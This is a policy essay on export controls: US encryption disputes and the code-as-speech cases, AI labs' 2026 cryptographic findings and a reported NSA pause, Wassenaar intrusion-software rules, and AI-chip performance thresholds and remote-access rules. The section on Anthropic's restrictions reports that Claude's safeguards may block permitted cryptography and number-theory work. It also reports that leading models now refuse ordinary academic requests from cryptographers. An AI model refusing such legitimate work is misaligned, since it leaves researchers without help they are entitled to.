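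PGP had been circulating abroad for more than eight years, so foreign availability alone does not explain the timing. The growth of online commerce probably mattered more, because it gave banks, shops and software companies a common reason to lobby. The controls had also been of some use to the NSA. For much of the 1990s they kept strong encryption out of the ordinary American software that foreigners used, even though a determined foreigner could easily find PGP. Under the technical review, officials still saw many commercial products before export.

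### What the courts held

Two lawsuits tested whether the government could require a licence for publishing source code at all. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption method called Snuffle. The State Department told him he needed a licence, and he sued in 1995. In April 1996 Judge Marilyn Hall Patel, of the federal district court in San Francisco, held that source code is speech under the First Amendment and allowed the case to go ahead. That December she held that the State Department's licensing of encryption software was an unconstitutional prior restraint, because it set no time limit for decisions, provided no prompt court review and did not require the government to defend a refusal in court. In August 1997 she reached the same conclusion about the new Commerce Department rules.

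A Ninth Circuit panel upheld the district judge's ruling by two votes to one in May 1999. The majority held that the rules gave officials too much discretion over a form of scientific expression, without adequate procedural safeguards. It limited its decision to source code and did not hold that all software is speech. The full court then agreed to rehear the case and withdrew the panel's opinion, so the opinion has no force as precedent. The full court never decided the appeal, because the 2000 rule changed the regulations in dispute and the case returned to the district court. The district court dismissed it in 2003, after the government said it would not enforce the remaining rules against the work Bernstein had described.

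Peter Junger, a law professor at Case Western Reserve University, wanted to put encryption programs on his course website. The Commerce Department told him in 1997 that four of them needed export licences but that a chapter of his textbook on the subject did not. A district court ruled against him in 1998, reasoning that source code is mainly a functional device. The Sixth Circuit Court of Appeals reversed in April 2000, holding that the First Amendment protects source code because code is "an expressive means for the exchange of information and ideas about computer programming". But it said that courts may weigh what the code can do against its value as speech. It did not strike down the export rules, and it sent the case back for the lower court to consider the 2000 changes to them.

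*Junger* is therefore the stronger authority for the idea that code is speech, although people cite *Bernstein* more often. Neither case left a binding appellate ruling that the government may not require a license to publish encryption code. Both cases also involved people who wanted to publish, unlike the AI companies in 2026.

### What the AI companies found

At first, AI companies published their work on encryption much as academics did. In July 2026 Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described two advances its researchers had made with the model Claude Mythos Preview. Neither affected a system in use, so the company could publish them with little risk. On 30 November it published further theoretical results about a family of newer encryption methods. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) report in *The world is not ending* that independent cryptographers said the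 results posed no practical threat.

The companies handled another set of findings very differently. On 5 December Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, issued a joint statement saying that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, so a software update to one product would not remove them. They do not affect the US government's standards for post-quantum cryptography, encryption designed to withstand future quantum computers. The companies had reported the findings to the government and consulted it on "what to disclose and when". They had also restricted access to the results and decided not to publish their methods.

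The NSA had already warned the public on 2 December, without giving details. In an advisory quoted in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026), the agency told operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum methods. It said AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption in current use, and called the danger significant. But on the same day the NSA, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and the White House cyber office said there was no "immediate and widespread threat".

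Those messages confused many people, though they are compatible. Adversaries already store encrypted messages, hoping to read them later, so a weakness that nobody can yet exploit widely may still endanger secrets that must be kept for years. Eight technology companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, backed the call to change systems. Anthropic and OpenAI brought their own deadlines forward from several years away to the first half of 2027.

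### The reported request to pause

The companies, the NSA and British officials have all confirmed that the findings exist. The evidence that the NSA asked anyone to stop work is weaker because it comes from unnamed sources. The New York Times reported on 3 December that the agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and confine any further work to a small team that coordinates with the NSA. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the request came weeks before the public warning, and that neither the agency nor the companies had confirmed or denied it by 4 December.

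In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) traced the talks to the summer, when Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told officials that their models were progressing faster than expected on the relevant mathematics. He wrote that the administration asked the labs to pause, and that it was unclear whether all of them did. Some intelligence officials feared that China would steal the work. VandeHei also reported that the NSA sometimes slows the release of new models, which is a separate and less public form of control.

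According to The Yeshiva World's *CODE-BREAKING FEARS*, Reuters went on to report on 6 December that all three companies had paused at the NSA's request, Anthropic from October, Google from November and OpenAI more recently. The NSA was also considering lasting restrictions, which it had shared with the companies. People doing sensitive cryptography work in the AI industry would need government security clearances, the NSA would see important findings before publication, and commercial users would be less able to look for weaknesses with AI. Two unnamed people described these plans, which the NSA may change or drop.

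The joint statement of 5 December does not mention a pause. It says that the companies test their models' cryptographic abilities before release, which suggests that the work is continuing but does not prove it. The companies also chose not to reveal exactly when they made the discoveries, so outsiders cannot tell whether the discoveries came before or after the reported requests.

The NSA responded on 8 December. *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) presented the response as pushback against the reports of a pause. *Un cri de cœur chiffré* (Grubbs, 2026), an essay by an academic cryptographer at the University of Michigan, summarises it more precisely. The agency said that it works with the labs to protect their research and staff from foreign spies, and denied that it wants to slow technological progress. An agency could believe both things and still have asked for a pause in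 one field, so the denial does not settle whether the NSA did.

### Voluntary review in 1981 and the request of 2026

The NSA had no clear power to stop publication in 1981, and the reports from 2026 mention no order, licence requirement or penalty. But voluntary review began once an author had a manuscript, whereas a pause prevents the author from producing one.

| | Voluntary review, 1981 | Reported request, 2026 |
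|---|---|---|
| Who does the research | Mainly university mathematicians and computer scientists | Staff at a few AI companies, often with unreleased models |
| Who could publish | Any author with a willing journal | The companies, which control the findings and the models |
| What the NSA wanted | To see papers first and suggest changes | A pause, then work by a small team in contact with the agency |
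| Legal force | None; authors could refuse | No legal basis made public |
| What the NSA feared | Better foreign codes and exposure of weaknesses in American ones | Theft by China and early exposure of weaknesses in systems still in use |
| What critics feared | Pressure on authors and a slow drift towards compulsory censorship | Lost access to research tools, and foreign rivals making the same discoveries |

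A voluntary request is also likely to be more effective now than in 1981, when the NSA had to persuade scattered academics, many of whom disliked secrecy on principle and built their careers on publishing. In 2026 it could speak to three companies, which have commercial reasons to stay on good terms with the government. Anthropic had already seen in June how quickly officials could restrict its products. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, made no threats in his statement of 5 December, but he said it was "critical" for the companies to act responsibly, as they had committed to do in an agreement he called the White House Accord.

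Export law might also apply, because the exemption for published work doesn't cover methods the companies keep secret. The control list covers some products designed to break encryption and the technology for developing them, so sharing an unpublished method with a foreign colleague could require a license, depending on the method and on which exceptions apply.

A compulsory first look at findings would revive the constitutional argument from 1978. Security clearances might let the government avoid part of it, because clearance holders sign secrecy agreements. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court enforced a former CIA officer's promise to submit his writing for review. A researcher who signed such a promise would be in a weaker position than Bernstein, who had made no such promise. It is uncertain how far that reasoning would extend to mathematics that a private company paid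 to discover. Clearances also normally go only to US citizens, so requiring them could shut foreign employees out of their own projects.

### Careful disclosure without slower research

Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT professor who won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography, accepts part of the government's case in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026). She welcomes closer coordination between AI companies, security agencies and cryptographers, and thinks researchers should disclose dangerous findings carefully, especially when others need time to assess the damage and protect their systems. But she opposes "slowing down scientific discovery itself". People have good reason to trust an encryption method only after experts have tried hard to break it, and no country or small group of companies can expect to keep mathematics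 to itself. Goldwasser co-founded Duality Technologies, which sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in public confidence in the field.

The joint statement cites her argument, and the companies' stated policy is close to it. They withhold methods but defend the testing that produced them. The best reply from the NSA's side is that the findings could be stolen. Careful disclosure assumes that a company can keep a finding secret while everyone else changes their systems. If Chinese spies can copy the company's files, each new discovery may help them before it helps the public, and a pause would at least leave them less to steal.

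A pause may not gain much time. Some experts estimate that the best Chinese models are only about 90 days behind the leading American ones. Even if that gap held for cryptography, it would be shorter than the time Anthropic and OpenAI have given themselves to move their own systems, and many organisations will take longer. The independent security expert Christopher Soghoian told Reuters that there was "no way to maintain a monopoly over math". A short pause could still be useful while a company improves its security or warns the makers of vulnerable systems. A permanent pause is harder to justify because others could still find the weaknesses.

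In *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research*, a commentary from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, Castro (2026) argues that limits on finding vulnerabilities could leave Americans more exposed. Engineers replacing an old system check whether the new one is sound by looking for the same kinds of flaws as an attacker would, so restrictions can hamper their work too.

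The effect on universities no longer depends only on the NSA's decisions. By 8 December Anthropic had banned customers from using Claude to develop new ways of breaking widely used encryption or to solve the mathematical problems on which that encryption relies. According to Grubbs, the ban applies even to customers in the company's programme for verified security researchers. Anthropic acknowledged that its safeguards might also block some permitted work, including the design of new encryption and research in number theory, but expected them to affect less than 0.006 per cent of sessions on its Opus models. Because cryptographers are a small share of all users, that figure is a poor measure of the effect on their field.

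Colleagues had already told Grubbs that the leading models now refuse their requests, sometimes for ordinary academic work the same models would have helped with weeks earlier. He fears that such limits could give the NSA the control over independent cryptography it failed to get in earlier disputes. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, endorsed government authority over sensitive cryptographic research, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, suggested reserving the ability to break encryption for government institutions and national laboratories. Grubbs expects large companies such as Google and Oracle to negotiate exceptions, while start-ups and independent researchers go without.

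## Hacking tools and security research under the Wassenaar Arrangement

Human rights groups worried that Western companies were helping repressive governments read their citizens' messages by selling them hacking tools. This was nearly the opposite of the concern in the encryption disputes, where officials feared that people abroad would be able to keep secrets from the US government. The Arab Spring uprisings brought such sales to light. According to Hinck's *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools* (2018), human rights organisations sued a French company over equipment supplied to the Libyan government, which activists said had enabled the torture of dissidents. Campaigners in Britain pressed their government to restrict exports of software that could intercept e-mails, instant messages and webcam pictures. In 2013 Britain and France took the problem to the Wassenaar Arrangement,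 whose members agreed to control tools for "intrusion software" and systems for monitoring internet traffic.

### A list that members apply themselves

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of 42 states that coordinate their export controls on conventional weapons and dual-use technology. It drew up its first control lists in 1996. Members include the United States, Russia, Turkey, South Africa and almost every EU country, but not China. According to *Wassenaar Arrangement*, a profile by the American non-profit NTI, members must maintain national controls like those of COCOM, the Cold War committee through which Western countries restricted exports to the Soviet bloc.

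The Arrangement cannot license exports or bind its members. Members agree changes to its control lists by consensus, normally at a meeting in Vienna each December, then write them into national law with their own exceptions and policies on refusing licences. For example, the European Commission updated the EU's list in September 2026 to match decisions from 2025 (The Brussels Times, *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential*, 2026). Israel is not a member, but its law adopts the lists automatically.

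Consensus also means that one country can block a change. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, reports that a Russian veto kept several items off the lists, and that a growing number of states and the EU have adopted controls outside the Arrangement as a result. In 2024 American and European officials discussed carrying on without Russia, according to WorldECR's *US, allies explore Russia's exclusion from Wassenaar export control regime* (2024). The need for consensus had already caused trouble for the United States in 2016, when it had to persuade 40 other governments to change the wording on intrusion software.

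### What the 2013 entry covered

Software had to meet two conditions to count as intrusion software. First, it had to be specially designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools, such as antivirus programs, or to defeat a device's protections. Second, it had to extract or change data, or alter the normal running of a program so that the program carried out instructions from outside. The definition named a few exclusions, including debuggers (tools for finding errors in programs) and software that owners install to track lost equipment. It did not depend on who used the software or whether the device's owner had agreed.

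The members controlled systems, equipment and software specially designed to generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software, and the technology required to develop intrusion software, but not intrusion software itself. Bratus, Locasto and Shubina (2014), in *Why Wassenaar Arrangement's Definitions of "Intrusion Software" and "Controlled Items"*, describe a "two-step conceptual structure" in which the definition of intrusion software only helps to identify the controlled items.

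This structure was meant to cover companies such as FinFisher and Hacking Team, which sold surveillance packages to governments, without restricting individual exploits, meaning code that takes advantage of a flaw. Experts involved in the negotiations told the website Just Security that they had not intended to control the exploits and malware that security researchers often use for legitimate purposes. But the two examples of controlled items in briefing slides on the Wassenaar Arrangement are a malware toolkit for police forces and penetration-testing software, which companies use to check their own defences. According to the slides, malware samples, open-source testing tools and reports to bug bounty schemes, which pay people for finding flaws, are not controlled.

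### The American proposal of 2015

Katie Moussouris, a security researcher who advised the US delegation, wrote in The Hill that every other member had put the 2013 controls into national law before the United States did. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed the American version in May 2015, in *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015). The proposal would have required a licence for every destination except Canada, with exceptions only for certain exports connected with the US government. It counted "proprietary research on the vulnerabilities and exploitation of computers" as controlled technology. BIS would also have refused licences by default for products that contained or supported rootkits, which hide inside a system, or zero-day exploits, which use flaws the maker does not yet know about.

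BIS expected to soften these terms by issuing broad licences to certain users. It admitted it did not know the effect on business, and asked whether the rule would harm legitimate research.

The proposed US rules drew almost 300 comments. Martin and Willis (2015), writing for Google, said the company might need thousands or even tens of thousands of licences, because its engineers in different countries discuss flaws by e-mail, in bug-tracking systems and sometimes in person. They wanted a standing exception for anyone who reports a flaw to the manufacturer. Symantec and FireEye, which sell security software, objected that the definition covered legitimate products that modify a running system to protect it. Even Privacy International, which had campaigned against the surveillance trade, complained in *US Publishes Proposed Rules Implementing 2013 Wassenaar Agreements* (2015) that the text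 lacked clear protection for research.

Bratus (2015), a Dartmouth College computer scientist, gave the most detailed account of what the rule would catch. Analysts study captured malware by running it in a sealed-off environment called a sandbox, which would have needed a licence because it has to communicate with the malware. Some material for security courses and competitions in which students break into deliberately weak programs would also have needed one. Cisco had released a tool that helped victims of one ransomware program recover their files, and Bratus pointed out that it met every condition for intrusion software.

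### Why a bug report could have needed a licence

Suppose a researcher at an American university finds a flaw in a smart meter made by a German company. (Smart meters are among the devices the definition mentions.) She writes a confidential report in which she describes the flaw, includes a short program proving that it can be exploited, and explains how to make such a program work reliably despite the meter's protections.

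BIS published answers to common questions about the proposal, which Bratus quotes and criticises. Under those answers, she could send the description freely. She could also send the program, because an exploit was intrusion software and therefore not controlled. But the explanation could count as technology for developing intrusion software, in which case she would have needed a licence to send it to Germany.

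She could have avoided the licence by agreeing with the company to make the explanation public. However, manufacturers often insist on confidentiality, and some flaws in installed equipment take years to repair. Bratus wrote that his group could not have studied devices for the electricity grid without signing a non-disclosure agreement. The publication test would have penalised the more careful researcher, as with the laboratory that withholds a dangerous result.

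She could also have sent the company only the description and the program. Its engineers would then have had to work out for themselves what she already knew, and Bratus warned that they might block her particular program without repairing the underlying flaw. Even if she had kept the explanation in the United States, showing it in the laboratory to a Chinese doctoral student who was helping her would have been a deemed export.

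The table compares the proposal with the rule that took effect in 2022. It assumes that the explanation is controlled technology, that she does not plan to publish it, and that she has no reason to expect misuse.

| Who receives the explanation | 2015 proposal | Rule from 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| The German manufacturer, to repair the meter | Licence needed | No licence |
| The Chinese student in her laboratory | Licence needed | No licence, unless he is acting for the Chinese government |
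| A German researcher with no part in the repair | Licence needed | No licence |
| An independent researcher in China with no part in the repair | Licence needed | Licence needed |

### The changes of 2017 and 2021

BIS dropped the proposal. In March 2016 Commerce Secretary Penny Pritzker said the United States would try to have the intrusion software controls removed. In December the other members would not agree even to the narrower wording the Americans wanted, but the US delegation had more success a year later.

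The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Information Security Controls* (2021) describes three main changes. The entry now covers tools for the "command and control" of intrusion software, instead of everything designed to operate or communicate with it. It leaves out software that only installs updates with the owner's permission. Finally, the control on technology no longer applies to "vulnerability disclosure" or "cyber incident response". (BIS dates all three changes to December 2017, but the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Summary of Changes* (2017) shows only the exemptions as new, so members may have agreed the "command and control" wording a year earlier.)

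Vulnerability disclosure means reporting a flaw to people "responsible for conducting or coordinating remediation", or analysing it with them, to get it fixed. Cyber incident response means giving the people who deal with a security incident the information they need. The same document can therefore be exempt or controlled, depending on the recipient's job and the sender's purpose.

The United States added the revised text to its own rules in October 2021, eight years after the original decision. According to the law firm Wiley's *Commerce Department Issues Long-Awaited Rule on Cybersecurity, Hacking Tools* (2021), the Commerce Department wanted to ensure American companies were not "fueling authoritarian practices". BIS also created a licence exception called Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE), which lets companies send the controlled items to most destinations without applying for a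 licence.

ACE does not cover countries under the heaviest US restrictions, such as Iran and Cuba. It also excludes most exports to government users in a much longer list of countries. Private users in China, Russia and some other countries can receive the items under ACE only for disclosure or incident response, unless they belong to a favoured group such as banks, hospitals and subsidiaries of US companies. An exporter also loses the exception if it knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use the item on a computer system without the owner's permission, a test of consent that the 2013 definition lacked.

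The new rule drew only 12 comments. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *EAR 'cyber rule' FAQs* (2022) cover some difficult cases. In one, an American specialist plans to train the security staff of a corporate partner in a country such as China. ACE covers the training, but if a few of that country's officials join the class, the specialist needs a licence. In another, a tester in the United States runs software on an American server to probe a foreign client's network. This is not an export, though the tester might need a licence to install the same software on the client's computers. The rules thus treated transfer and remote access differently for hacking tools before that difference became a problem for AI chips.

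BIS also had to close a loophole for tools with built-in encryption. These usually fall under the encryption entries of the control list, where a different licence exception applied that did not ban unauthorised intrusion. A seller could therefore have escaped the ban by adding encryption to a hacking tool. The final rule, in the Federal Register (2022), added the same ban to the encryption exception.

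### Effects on vendors and researchers

There is little evidence that the controls hindered surveillance vendors. The best example is VUPEN, a company that sold zero-day exploits to government agencies, including the NSA. Just Security reported that VUPEN announced after the 2013 decision that it would sell only to approved agencies in approved countries. But this was the company's own promise, and it concerned exploits, which the negotiators said they had not meant to control.

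The EU has controlled hacking tools since 2015, but Hinck noted in 2018 that reports of European companies selling surveillance software to Middle Eastern dictators had not stopped. The controls require a licence rather than banning sales, so a government that approves of the customer can allow the sale. Governments were still working out how to use these controls in March 2026, when Brockmann (2026) set out to clarify how they apply to commercial hacking tools in *Good Practice Guide on Applying Export Controls*.

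The burden on researchers is also hard to measure. The 2015 objections were predictions about a rule that never took effect. Other members applied the original wording but could do so more leniently than BIS had proposed, so their researchers' experience would not show what American researchers would have faced.

BIS estimated that the 2021 rule would lead to 170 extra licence applications a year, at a total cost of $2,520. The cost estimate assumes about half an hour for each form, at $30 an hour. It leaves out the time spent deciding whether an export requires a licence, and the value of any work that researchers abandon because they are unsure. One commenter called it a gross underestimate, but nobody gave BIS a better number.

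### Defining a tool by what it does

The 2013 entry defined intrusion software by technical function, and defenders need many of the same functions as attackers. Bratus wrote that a technique in an antivirus program may be "structurally indistinguishable" from one in malware and differ only in how someone uses it. A more precise technical description would not have solved that problem, so the members had to add exemptions based on purpose. The United States then added conditions on the recipient and on the consent of the system's owner.

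One company told BIS that, under these exemptions, it would have to check a foreign researcher for government connections before discussing a flaw with them, and that this would discourage cooperation. BIS accepted that exporters would sometimes have to check, but kept the requirement because governments could otherwise obtain tools through people working on their behalf. Others complained that the exemptions did not cover routine exchanges between researchers about attacks that had not happened yet. BIS replied that much of this information, such as descriptions of attackers' tactics, was never controlled.

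Function can still be a good test if the definition describes a whole product. The other 2013 entry, on internet surveillance, covers only systems that perform every function on a list, including collecting traffic from a national or large regional network, searching it for personal information and mapping the relationships between users. A firewall does not do all of these things, so the entry does not cover it. BIS also proposed this control in 2015 and received far fewer comments on it.

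General-purpose AI models pose a different problem for the intrusion software entry, because they may be able to find flaws and write exploits even if no one specially designed them for it. The entry is therefore a poor fit for the kind of cyber abilities at issue in the June 2026 order against Anthropic's Claude models.

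## AI chips and the performance numbers that divide commercial from controlled products

AI chips are as general-purpose as the models that run on them. The same processor can train a chatbot, forecast the weather or simulate a nuclear explosion, so rules based on a chip's designed purpose would not separate commercial from military use. BIS has instead controlled AI chips mainly by how fast they calculate, which engineers can work out from a specification sheet.

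### Measuring a chip

Under the October 2022 rule, a chip needed a licence for export to China if it met two conditions. Its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, was 4,800 or more, and it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Developers train large models on thousands of chips that constantly pass results to each other, so a chip with slow connections is less useful for that work, even if it calculates quickly.

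A year later BIS dropped the condition on connections. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) gave the speed measure its present name, total processing performance (TPP), and this formula:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulate operations that a chip can perform each second, in trillions. In each one, the chip multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total, which is most of the arithmetic in a neural network. The formula doubles the figure to count the multiplication and the addition separately. Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, already counts them separately in its specifications, so its published speeds only need multiplying by the bit length. (Nvidia also advertises a speed twice as high for calculations in which half the numbers are zero, but BIS does not use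 it.)

Total processing performance (TPP) multiplies trillions of operations a second by the bit length of the numbers used, because a chip usually works about twice as fast on numbers half as long. Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, or 624 trillion 8-bit ones, and its TPP is 4,992 either way. If a chip's TPP differs between bit lengths, the highest value counts.

BIS also introduced a second measure:

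Performance density = TPP ÷ area of the chip's silicon in square millimetres

Only silicon made with modern, non-planar transistors counts towards the area. The limit on performance density stops manufacturers from avoiding the TPP limit by dividing a powerful chip into smaller ones. For example, Nvidia's H100 has a TPP of 15,824 on 814 square millimetres. A quarter of that chip would have a TPP of 3,956, below the limit of 4,800, and a buyer could order four times as many. But its performance density would still be 19.4, far above the density limit.

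These were the 2023 thresholds for chips designed or marketed for data centres:

| TPP | Performance density | Export to China |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | Licence needed |
| 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | Licence needed |
| 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 | Exporter may notify BIS first instead of applying for a licence |
| 1,600 or more | 3.2 to 5.92 | Exporter may notify BIS first instead of applying for a licence |

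For other chips, such as those in gaming cards, only the 4,800 limit applied. The table below compares six Nvidia products with the two rules, using the company's published 16-bit speeds.

| Chip | Trillion operations per second | TPP | Density | Connection speed (GB/s) | 2022 rule | 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 600 | Controlled | Controlled |
| A800 | 312 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 400 | Free | Controlled |
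| H100 | 989 | 15,824 | 19.4 | 900 | Controlled | Controlled |
| H800 | 989 | 15,824 | 19.4 | 400 | Free | Controlled |
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 | Free | Free |
| RTX 4090 | 330 | 5,285 | 8.7 | 64 | Free | Controlled |

The RTX 4090 is a gaming graphics card. Its TPP was already above 4,800 in 2022, but it connects to the rest of the computer through an ordinary slot, at about a tenth of the speed specified in the rule. Once BIS removed the condition on connections, the card exceeded the only remaining limit. Games and neural networks need much the same arithmetic, so a limit based on arithmetic alone will eventually cover the best gaming cards.

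BIS anticipated this and let exporters of such cards notify it in advance instead of applying for a licence. Nvidia instead made a new version for China, the RTX 4090 D, with about 11 per cent fewer processing cores. Calculated the same way, the new card's TPP is about 4,707, so it needed neither a licence nor a notification.

### Chips built to fit the limits

Nvidia made the A800 and H800 in response to the 2022 rule. They calculated as fast as the A100 and H100 in the number formats used in AI, but their connections to other chips were slowed to 400 gigabytes per second. Chinese companies could buy them legally for about a year, and engineers could partly make up for the slower connections by arranging the work so that chips exchanged less data. The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek reported that it trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s.

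The 2023 rule controlled both chips, and Nvidia designed the H20 in response. Its TPP of 2,368 and density of 2.9 are just under the thresholds of 2,400 and 3.2. Nvidia reached those figures by disabling much of an H100's computing capacity. It kept the H100's full connection speed and gave the H20 faster memory, at about 4.0 terabytes per second compared with 3.35 for the original H100.

That memory made the H20 more useful than you would expect from its TPP. When a model writes an answer, the chip must reread the model's weights from memory for every few characters, and it often spends more time waiting for data than calculating. The H20 was therefore good for running large models, though poor for training them. Developers also increasingly improve models by having them produce many trial answers, which depends on the same ability to run them well.

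*Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* (Patel, Doug and colleagues, 2026), from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, describes these products as chips that Nvidia created "to circumvent US rules". Nvidia could answer that staying below a published limit is obeying it. Both descriptions are fair. With a precise threshold, manufacturers know exactly what they may sell, but they can also design products around it, so the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) revised its rule after each new product. In December 2024, BIS changed the controls again, restricting, among other things, exports of the high-bandwidth memory that Chinese companies needed for their own AI chips.

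### The H20 licence and its reversal

In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it now needed a licence to export H20 chips to China, but left the published thresholds unchanged. The requirement also covered any chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth or interconnect bandwidth, which the TPP limit does not measure. Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion, mostly for stock it could no longer sell and supplies it had agreed to buy.

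The government reversed course in July, when Nvidia announced that officials had assured it of licences. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the decision to trade talks in which the United States wanted Chinese rare-earth magnets. He also argued that America should sell China enough chips to keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. In August President Trump added the condition that Nvidia pay the government 15 per cent of its revenue from the sales. He said he had wanted the company's chief executive, Jensen Huang, "to pay us as a country something".

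In December 2025 Trump extended the approach to the H200, at 25 per cent, with similar terms for the chipmakers AMD and Intel. The H200 has the same processor as the H100, so its TPP is almost seven times the H20's, and it has more and faster memory than the H100. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) carried out the change in January. The default had been to refuse such exports to China and Macau. Officials now consider each application on its merits if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The new TPP ceiling is more than four times the 4,800 at which control begins.

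### The 25 per cent charge

The US government collects the charge through an import duty. Factories in Taiwan make the H200, but the January rule requires an independent laboratory to test each shipment before it leaves the United States for China. Nvidia must therefore bring the chips into the country first, and a presidential proclamation of 14 January puts a 25 per cent import duty on them, which would be $7,500 on a chip that customs officers value at $30,000. The duty does not apply to chips for American data centres, research, public bodies or almost any other domestic use, so in practice it falls on chips bound for China.

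Dong (2026), in *Trump's Illegal AI Chip Export Controls, and Who Can Challenge Them*, argues that this is unlawful. Dong, a lawyer at the advocacy group Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, relies mainly on the text of ECRA, which bars the government from charging any fee for handling an export licence application. The government can reply that customs officers collect the 25 per cent as a tariff, separately from any licence. Dong answers that the duty is still the price of using the licence, because the government requires the detour that triggers it.

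She also argues that the Constitution lets only Congress impose taxes, and that the tariff law Trump invoked lets him restrict imports that threaten national security, which these chips don't do if they are leaving the country again. Her second constitutional argument is that the Constitution forbids any "Tax or Duty" on exports from a state. The fee argument applies more strongly to the 15 per cent deal, because Trump tied the payment directly to the licences. The 25 per cent duty is more vulnerable to the ban on export taxes, because the H200s leave from American soil, while the H20s could go straight from Taiwan.

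ECRA shields most BIS decisions from the usual lawsuits against federal agencies, but Dong argues that courts can still stop an agency that breaks a clear statutory prohibition. She says the possible plaintiffs include cloud companies that rent chips to Chinese customers, American AI developers whose rivals would gain computing power, and even Huawei, which competes with Nvidia in China. States could sue over lost tax revenue. The companies most directly involved have little reason to sue, since Nvidia wants the sales and its Chinese customers would probably rather pay more than lose the chips.

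Whatever its legality, the charge makes it harder to say what the limit is for. A Chinese laboratory that could use H200s to develop weapons could still do so after the US government took its share. If the chips are safe enough to sell, the security case for requiring a licence is weak. A charge might still help security by raising the price of the chips so that China bought fewer. But according to Dong, Nvidia has acknowledged that it may be unable to pass on "all or any" of the 15 per cent. If Nvidia absorbed the whole charge, its customers would have no reason to buy less. The government would also collect more money with every licence it approved.

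Lutnick's argument about dependence implies that the sales themselves are good for security. That position is coherent, and ECRA's emphasis on American technological leadership gives it some support. But it does not explain the charge either, because a government that wanted Chinese developers to stay with Nvidia would not make Nvidia's sales less profitable.

Other conditions in the January rule have a clear security purpose. The laboratory tests check that a chip matches the exporter's description. The rule, as published in the Federal Register, also requires applicants to list remote users who are located, or have a parent company, in China, Russia, Iran or five other countries. These conditions would work equally well without the charge.

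### Remote use and the rule of November 2026

The list of remote users reflected a gap that officials had known about for years, which let Chinese companies rent H100s they could not import. BIS had advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing power over the internet was not subject to the EAR, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*.

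BIS closed part of the gap in November 2023. Since then, companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo have needed a licence to receive advanced chips anywhere in the world, according to Hogan Lovells' *BIS’s new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement*. Some exporters may have thought this requirement had lapsed when BIS stopped enforcing other rules in 2025. BIS confirmed in guidance on 31 May 2026 that it still applied, as Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement pause has limits* reports. In the same guidance, BIS told genuine data centre operators that they did not have to stop using chips they already had, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS clarifies export licensing requirement for advanced computing items* (2026).

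But that requirement depended on who received the chips, so a Malaysian company could still import them and rent them to a Chinese one. The New York Times reported that a company called Speedmatrix operated Nvidia chips for the Chinese technology group Alibaba at a data centre in Johor, Malaysia.

The end-use control of 19 November 2026 reaches such arrangements through the chips, while renting one out is still not an export in itself. It applies when an exporter knows that a data centre will provide "significant" computing to the restricted companies. In the EAR, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability, so an exporter gains nothing by not asking. (A bill that would put remote access directly under export control, the Remote Access Security Act, has passed the House of Representatives.)

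"Significant" means a total of more than 12,000,000 TPP, or about 760 H100s. DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s would have totaled 32 million. DeepSeek reported about 2.8 million chip-hours for the final training of V3, which would take 760 H800s about five months. A Chinese company below the threshold can therefore still do serious work abroad, but it would take far too long to train a leading model of 2026.

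According to Morrison Foerster, a covered American chip remains controlled even inside a foreign-made server. The usual exemption for foreign products with little American content does not apply. The control also binds later holders of the chip, even those who had no part in the original sale.

The rule separately requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the customer is. It describes these countries as having "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). Companies headquartered in the US do not need this licence for their own data centres there if the exporter files monthly reports.

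The table shows how the requirements combine for new purchases, assuming that the exporter knows who the customers are and that each data centre has at most one Chinese customer.

| Who buys the chips | Who uses them | Before the rule | Since 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia | The subsidiary | Licence needed | Licence needed |
| A Malaysian operator | A Chinese company, renting 1,000 H100s | No licence | Licence needed, because of both the country and the end use |
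| A Malaysian operator | Local hospitals | No licence | Licence needed, because of the country |
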